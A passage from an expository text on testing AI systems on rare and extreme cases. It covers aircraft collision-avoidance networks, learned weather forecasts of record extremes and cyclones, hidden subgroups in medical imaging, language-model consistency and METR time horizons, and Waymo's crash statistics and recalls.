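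Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. With the aircraft converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so one would expect more than nine in ten batches to contain none. In those simulations, no failure involved an aircraft faster than 343 ft per second, although the backward search had found one at 964 ft per second.

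Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with the original table, so we cannot tell whether compression caused the failures. For an encounter in which a slow aircraft turned too late, they suggest changing the system's design by extending the detection range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. If the table gives the same bad advice, a Safety Net will reproduce it exactly. Engineers would therefore have to analyse a Safety Net in a closed loop too, to show that it prevents collisions. Its rounded inputs should suit Bak and Tran's method.

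### Between and beyond the grid points

A Safety Net is correct at the grid points, but aircraft are almost always between them. The HCAS grid has a bearing only every 9 degrees, so rounding to the nearest grid point can shift an intruder sideways by more than 3,000 ft when it is 40,000 ft away, and by at most about 80 ft when it is 1,000 ft away. The advice stored at the nearest point may therefore not be the best for the true position. Julian and colleagues attribute their network's good results in simulation to gradual change between grid points, which rounding removes.

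The real systems are much larger than HCAS and VCAS. The standards for ACAS Xu cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots, while HCAS fixes both speeds at about 120. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one ACAS Xu network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. Checking them all would still be practical, taking about seven hours per network on their workstation, but storing the errors might not be. If 40 such networks were wrong as often as the HCAS networks, the list of errors would need at least 2 GB even in a compact format, four times the memory of the flight computer.

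Most tasks have no complete table. About $10^{7398}$ different images are possible even at the small size of CIFAR-10 photographs. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitoring a system in operation is difficult because the right answers are not available then. A Safety Net can correct its network in flight only because a slower calculation has already produced the right answers.

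## Tests on rare and extreme cases: weather, medicine and language models

Developers can test a network on recorded cases even when no formula or complete table gives the right answers. They pick out the rare or extreme cases and compare the network's error on them with its error on all cases. Every case in such a test happened, whereas a search may produce inputs that never occur. Weather forecasting has the best records, which cover the whole globe for decades, and people can die when a forecast misses a record heatwave or a violent hurricane. Medical archives and examination questions allow similar tests on a smaller scale.

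### Heat, cold and wind beyond the training data

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion and heating of the air. Learned models are neural networks that take the current state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with ECMWF's physics-based model HRES. For every grid cell on land and every calendar month, they looked up the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the training period of nearly all these models. They then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. They found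 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone.

Across all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

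The learned models mostly underestimated how extreme the records were, with forecasts too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the most extreme training examples loosely limited the forecasts. The models also forecast too few records, and different models tended to make errors on the same events.

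Other comparisons gave different results. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, which found that learned models were slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind events. Results also differ between studies of single events. In a talk about their results, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

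### Why squared-error training pulls forecasts towards the middle

Suppose that a certain kind of summer weather leads to 30 °C nine times out of ten and to 40 °C otherwise, and that the local record is 38 °C. A network that learns by squared error looks for the forecast $m$ with the smallest value of

$$0.9\,(m-30)^2+0.1\,(m-40)^2.$$

The minimum is at $m=31$, the average of the possible temperatures, so the network forecasts 31 °C on every such day. That temperature never occurs, and the network never forecasts a record. This happens even when training works correctly, and more examples of the same kind would not change the result.

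The next table compares this forecast with two others. It gives the root mean square error (RMSE) in degrees, which is the $L^2$ error from the first section.

| Forecast | RMSE on all days | RMSE on 40 °C days |
|---|---|---|
| always 31 °C | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 30 °C or 40 °C at random, with the right odds | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| always 40 °C | 9.5 | 0 |

The last column shows how choosing cases after the outcomes are known distorts a comparison. Someone who forecasts 40 °C every day is a useless forecaster but has a perfect score on the record days. Testing only on extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. To address this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecasts of both HRES and a version of GraphCast exceeded the old record, regardless of the outcome. HRES still had smaller errors, though this test included far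 fewer cases.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was unfair. GraphCast and similar models estimate the average of the possible outcomes, as in the first row of the table, while HRES simulates just one possible outcome, as in the second row.

This objection explains why the learned models forecast too few records. It does not explain their larger errors on record days, because the random simulation in the table does slightly worse than the average even on those days. Either HRES had better information about those days, or it tended to forecast extremes, or the learned models fell short of the average they should have predicted. Wessel and colleagues' data fit either of the first two explanations. On record days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's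 other simulations in more than 80 per cent of cases, whereas a random simulation would be warmer only about half the time.

The 162,751 heat records also amount to far fewer independent tests, because one heatwave can break the record in thousands of neighbouring grid cells. Zhang and colleagues got the same ranking when they kept only the largest excess per month in each cell, but one heatwave can still be counted in many neighbouring cells.

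### Forecasting probabilities instead of one temperature

Forecasting centres usually run an *ensemble*, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. If 5 of 50 simulations exceed the record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 10 per cent. Several newer learned models also produce ensembles and do not average out the extremes.

The *Brier score* for such forecasts is the average of $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example above, a forecaster who always gives the true probability of 10 per cent scores $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which is better than ruling out a record every day (0.10) or predicting one every day (0.90). The score uses all days, so it does not require selecting cases by their outcome.

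Wessel and colleagues scored two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also scored a version of the physics-based ensemble statistically corrected for its past errors, which is closer to what weather services publish.

| Record-breaking heat in 2022 | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
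|---|---|---|---|---|
| improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| records above every simulation in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

On the record days, the average of the physics-based ensemble had an RMSE of 2.8 to 4.1 degrees, depending on the lead time, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 degrees for the two learned ensembles and the corrected one.

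The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned models, but only by forecasting about 1.4 times as many as occurred, so counting misses alone is not enough. The learned ensembles forecast nearly the right number of records. They improved on the physics-based ensemble by 17 and 25 per cent for temperature in general and by about as much for records, so for these models good average performance went with good forecasts of extremes.

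In the July 2022 heatwave in London, for example, all the physics-based simulations forecast temperatures that were too low, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual temperature.

The ranking depends partly on what counts as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, which is its best estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. The analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, by 7 to 10 per cent three days ahead and by 16 to 19 per cent half a day later. But even the learned ensembles missed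 about half of the stations' records entirely, while the physics-based one missed 62 to 63 per cent.

The study covers one year and one variable, temperature, which changes smoothly from place to place. WeatherGen's advantage on records was only 1 to 2 per cent in Australia. Wessel and colleagues also accept that learned models may still have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Olivetti describes the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested as an older generation, and Fischer calls the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

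### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

A controlled experiment can test extrapolation more directly than records can. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, another learned weather model, on altered versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. In one version they deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Because stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. In a control version they deleted the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones.

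They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The model trained on all the data and the control model forecast these storms' strengthening fairly well but underestimated it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all their forecasts predicted pressures below 970 hPa.

The model trained without strong cyclones failed on all 20 storms. Its forecasts followed a growing storm for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa. After that, the predicted storm almost stopped deepening, and its pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. An emergency manager would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecast was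 unreliable.

The defect did not show up in average errors. The three models had similar errors on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and predicted the tracks of the strong storms about equally well. The control model was missing just as much data, so the absence of strong storms must have caused the failure.

The training data still included the deleted pressures outside the tropics, where the pressure in winter storms often falls below 988 hPa. These examples did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because winter storms draw their energy from a different process and have a different pattern of winds. However, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the model could still forecast them there by learning from those in other oceans. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all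 the data.

This may explain why the results on heat differ from those on cyclones. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so a model that transfers what it has learned between places may not have to extrapolate, but no place in the training data has examples of a cyclone stronger than any in that data. Sun and colleagues tested only one older model because retraining takes a lot of computing (each of the 25 versions they trained took about a week on four graphics processors), but they expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way.

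### Hurricane tracks and hurricane winds

Learned models trained on data that include strong cyclones are now among the best at predicting a storm's path. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested several of them on 178 tropical cyclones. For storms in 2025, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual positions. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and an operational version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did so on 78 per cent.

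Both models still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within about 10 per cent of the reference. A network has many examples of the large-scale winds that mostly determine a storm's track, but few training samples contain the small core on which its peak wind depends.

Records from actual hurricane seasons show a similar split. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model predicted tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025 but showed basically no skill at predicting intensity. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was an exception and did far better overall. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts, found that the DeepMind model's short-range track forecasts were slightly better than its own in 2025. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model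 that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model outperformed all other publicly available track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to early September 2026.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Researchers can find the extremes in weather data by sorting the temperatures, but the dangerous cases in medical data often have no label. An archive may record that an X-ray shows a disease but not which form, so a test on the archive can measure only the overall accuracy across all forms.

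Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). *Hidden stratification* means that the data contains unlabelled subgroups on which a network's performance differs. They found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subgroups.

One example is pneumothorax, air around a lung that can make it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many of the archived X-rays show patients who already have one, so a network can learn to recognise the drain. The network scored 0.87 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without one, who still need a diagnosis.

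The fewer the affected cases in a test set, the less such a failure lowers the average. Suppose an archive has 1,000 X-rays of patients with the disease, 800 with a drain and 200 without, and a network detects the disease in 95 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Its overall detection rate is 88 per cent. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, the rate would be 60 per cent. The change in the proportion of patients with drains is a distribution shift, even though the disease and the scanner are the same.

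If developers know the subgroups, they can train for the worst one. The standard method, GroupDRO, minimises

$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\phi(x),y)\,\big|\,g\big],$$

the average loss in whichever group $g$ has the highest. With a single group this is the ordinary average, and if every input were its own group it would be the worst-case loss. The result therefore depends on how finely somebody has divided the data. Small groups also limit what a test can show. By the rule of three, 50 cases of a rare subtype without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of 6 per cent.

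Finding the groups remains the main difficulty. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for exposing subgroups when records are incomplete. The paper notes that failures that matter to doctors may occur in groups that developers' data does not identify. For example, a hospital may record age and sex but not a subtle artefact from one of its scanners.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why the usual alternatives also fall short. Detectors of unusual images catch obvious outliers but miss subtle changes in how a machine took the X-ray. Another approach groups images by the network's internal values and looks for groups with many errors. But training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so these values may not contain the difference that causes the errors.

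### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two networks with the same test score can also perform differently in use. Suppose that every training and test image of a disease shows both a shadow and a blurred edge. One network relies on the shadow and another on the edge, and both score 100 per cent. At a new hospital, a tenth of the patients with the disease have only the shadow, and the second network misses all of them. The developers could not have known from the original test that the first network was the better choice.

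D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images can differ more on unusual ones, even when only the random numbers used in training were changed. They trained fifty networks of the same design on the same data to classify photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On artificially pixelated images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points. Their networks for detecting eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the ordinary test set.

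They called the cause *underspecification*, meaning that many solutions fit the training data and score equally well on the test, so neither determines which one the training algorithm will reach. Adcock and Dexter's networks, trained on samples of a known formula, were similarly unconstrained between the samples. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a network's published accuracy after the developer retrains it, even if the new version has the same test score.

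Researchers have since applied such *stress tests* to medical imaging, language and clinical prediction, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025). For a model of prostate cancer, that paper also uses doctors' experience to choose among the solutions that the data allows. A related technique is a shape constraint, which might require that the predicted risk never fall when a warning sign gets worse. Constraints like these remove only the solutions that a doctor can recognise as wrong in advance, so they cannot remove one that depends on something nobody thought of, such as the make of the camera.

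### Asking a language model the same question twice

Researchers can find errors in language models, the networks behind chatbots, without knowing the right answers. Two versions of a medical question that mean the same thing have the same correct answer, so if a model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. If a model changes its answer on 20 per cent of such pairs, at least one in ten of all its answers is wrong. Matching answers do not prove that the model is right, because it can be wrong both times.

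In 2025 Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or emotional wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The language models they tested became about 7 to 9 per cent more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. When that advice is wrong, it can delay urgent treatment.

In the same year, Bedi and colleagues changed examination questions more substantially, replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". On 68 such questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 fell by about 9 percentage points and that of Llama 3.3 by about 38. A doctor who had worked out the answer would notice that it was missing, so the drop suggests that the models partly relied on recognising familiar options. Questions whose correct answer is "none" may also be unusual, which would make the test harder for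 reasons largely unrelated to medicine. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may be more consistent.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random. An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them, but repeated runs do. A model with a 90 per cent success rate might succeed every time on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, or nine times out of ten on every task. If each task is run eight times, the model succeeds every time on 90 per cent of tasks in the first case, but on only $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, in the second.

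In 2024 Yao and colleagues repeatedly tested models on simulated customer service tasks. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, completed fewer than half of the tasks in a single attempt. On the retail tasks, it succeeded in all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the difference between consistent and occasional failure still matters for safety. An engineer can find and exclude a task on which a model always fails, but a model that fails a task one time in ten may pass several tests before the problem appears.

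### What time horizons show about reliability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, most of which involve software, and runs the model on it. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. In a convenient form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

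$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The *50% time horizon* $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of almost eleven. The 50% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

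The two horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.58, for which the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The exact figure means little, because it depends on a few very short tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. A handful of badly written tasks would also limit the measured success rate, however good the model was. But the curve is so flat that reliability improves only slowly as tasks get shorter.

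Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. People had timed only 5 of those 31 tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. On this set, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. By May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

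At its 80% horizon, however long that horizon is, a model fails one task in five, which is far too often for safety-critical use. For 27-minute tasks, that is one failure in every two and a quarter hours of human work, more than 400 million times the rate that the FAA accepts for catastrophic failures in flight. Most failed software tasks harm nobody, and a programmer can often detect the failure and run the task again. There may be no chance to try again after a controller overloads a power line or turns an aircraft the wrong way.

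## Records of deployed systems: automated driving

Driverless taxis carry people through ordinary traffic, so their record shows how often dangerous conditions really occur and who gets hurt, which no test set or simulator can do. The most detailed figures come from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. But crash reports often give the outcome without the cause, near misses may go unreported, and the record contains nothing about conditions the cars have not yet met.

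### How many miles it takes to show that few people die

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no worse. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives the answer:

$$n\approx\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

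A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Every death increases that distance. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death, which requires about 435 million miles, and 6.3 after two, which requires about 578 million.

It takes much longer to show that the cars are slightly better than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 11 billion miles of driving would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a death rate 20 per cent below the human one. Detecting a rate 5 per cent below it would take 215 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

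By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is enough to compare injuries, but Waymo says it is too little to draw a conclusion about deaths, and the company does not publish a separate count of them. If the true death rate were 80 per cent below that of human drivers, 578 million miles would give a good chance of showing that the cars are safer. At the rate of more than 4 million miles a week given in an earlier Waymo update, the cars would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

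The calculation assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But Waymo keeps updating its software and adding cities. At 4 million miles a week, one software version would have to run unchanged for 69 weeks to accumulate 275 million miles.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences up to June 2026, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

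| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault and does not publish who was to blame, so the figures do not show how many crashes its software could have prevented.

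Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes were 92 per cent lower for pedestrians, 82 per cent lower for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 per cent lower at intersections. The mileage has since grown almost fivefold, and these reductions have barely changed, except that the one for cyclists has risen to 86 per cent.

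### Objections to the human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark and is therefore sensitive to errors in it. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in all five cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Police records miss many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage. To allow for this, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower.

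Critics can also make the opposite mistake by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate would look twice as high if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own cars.

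The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on road traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that put alcohol in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Removing the same share of the 58 serious crashes would leave 34, compared with Waymo's three, though this is a rough calculation because the total still includes the drunk drivers' miles. To account for the age of the cars, a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with drivers of cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

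A driverless car also has no driver to injure, and sometimes nobody is in it. This could explain part of the drop in injuries, but airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by just as much.

Other limits of Waymo's comparison with human drivers are harder to address. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night. The comparison excludes freeways and covers cities that get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit vehicles that were not touched. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison doesn't include that crash.

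None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries on city streets. They matter more if someone uses the same figures to predict how the cars will perform elsewhere.

### The school-bus fault

Crash rates do not capture dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, based on talks with the company and the roughly 2 million miles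 its cars were driving each week.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as buses. That feature caused no known trouble near school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. The fault was in all 3,067 driverless vehicles. Waymo replaced the software between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

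The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, according to the district's letter in Government Technology, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five incidents happened after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

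The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour considerably and has had no citations since March 2026.

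### Why a failure of the car may not be a failure of the network

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a human assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

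A count of violations would not distinguish this incident from the ones in the autumn, although in this one the car registered uncertainty and requested help. A driverless car combines neural networks with sensors, maps, human-written rules and remote staff, and any of these can fail. Even the autumn incidents arose because a new prediction method interacted badly with an older feature, and the recall report does not state whether either was a neural network.

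For the same reason, a good crash record is not evidence that the networks rarely make errors. Sensors, rules or another driver braking may prevent a collision after a wrong output, just as later advisories can correct an earlier one in aircraft collision avoidance. An investigator has to reconstruct what each part did to find out which one failed.

### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Three more groups of failures led to recalls in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), 3,791 vehicles could do the same. As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational domain, using maps and weather data to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood.

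On each of two days, several Waymo cars failed on freeways. In Phoenix on 19 April, Waymo recorded five cases of its cars driving past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars did not recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated the software and returned to them on 25 June.

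The problem recurred, and by November California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because of repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall for cars that enter closed lanes, but had not yet finished a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, these incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

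A second recall on the same day did follow a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

School buses, floods and police officers in the road are familiar to human drivers, but cars encounter them on too few miles to affect the average much. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a more serious crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Until they report, it is unclear whether a careful human driver could have avoided hitting the child.

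### One fault in every car

People who pass a stopped school bus mostly do so for unrelated reasons, such as being late or looking at a phone. Cars with the same software share the same faults, so their failures are more likely to occur together.

Suppose that each of 1,000 human drivers independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any day. They would average one error a day, and would make ten or more on the same day about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose that 1,000 identical cars drive perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when some rare condition makes all of them fail. The average is still one error a day, but emergency services that can deal with one crash a day could not deal with 1,000. The damage may be worse if the cars block one another or the ambulances.

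The average is also much harder to measure for the identical cars. A record of 100 days has a 90 per cent chance of containing no errors, even though it covers 100,000 car-days. Applying the rule of three to an error-free record of that length would give an upper limit of about 3 errors in 100,000 car-days, but the true rate is 33 times higher. The car-days are not independent tests, because the cars all fail or all succeed together. Waymo's record is probably between the two examples, since its cars meet different conditions at any moment. However, five failures in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another suggest that independence is a poor assumption for freeway closures.

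Shared software also lets a company fix its whole fleet quickly. Waymo replaced the software in more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. A company can also take its whole fleet off freeways or out of flooded districts within hours. These measures only help once somebody has noticed the fault, and the school-bus incidents after November 2025 show that the first repair may not be enough. A new release can also introduce faults as quickly as it removes old ones, as the August 2025 release did.

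### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng describe the underlying difficulty in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are so rare among the enormous number of possible traffic situations that most driving data contains almost no information about them. This affects training as well as testing. If one encounter in a million is dangerous, a small batch of training examples will nearly always contain no dangerous encounters, so gradient descent on that batch will not train the network to handle one.

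In Kalra and Paddock's calculations, the relative precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events, not the number of miles. After $x$ deaths, the 95 per cent interval extends about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate in either direction. Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were ten times safer, it would take 88 billion miles.

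Simulation can get around this by making dangerous encounters more frequent and then correcting for it. For example, suppose that another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the driverless car crashes in one out of 100 of those cases. The true crash rate is one in a million encounters. A simulator could make half of all encounters sharp cut-ins. In 10,000 simulated encounters, there would be about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash counts only for the ratio between the real and the simulated frequency of cut-ins:

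$$\frac{50}{10{,}000}\times\frac{0.0001}{0.5}=10^{-6}.$$

The result is the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million encounters, 5,000 times as many, to produce 50 crashes. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*.

Feng, Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate version in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to manoeuvre dangerously at the right moments, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that learning focused on the critical ones. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it.

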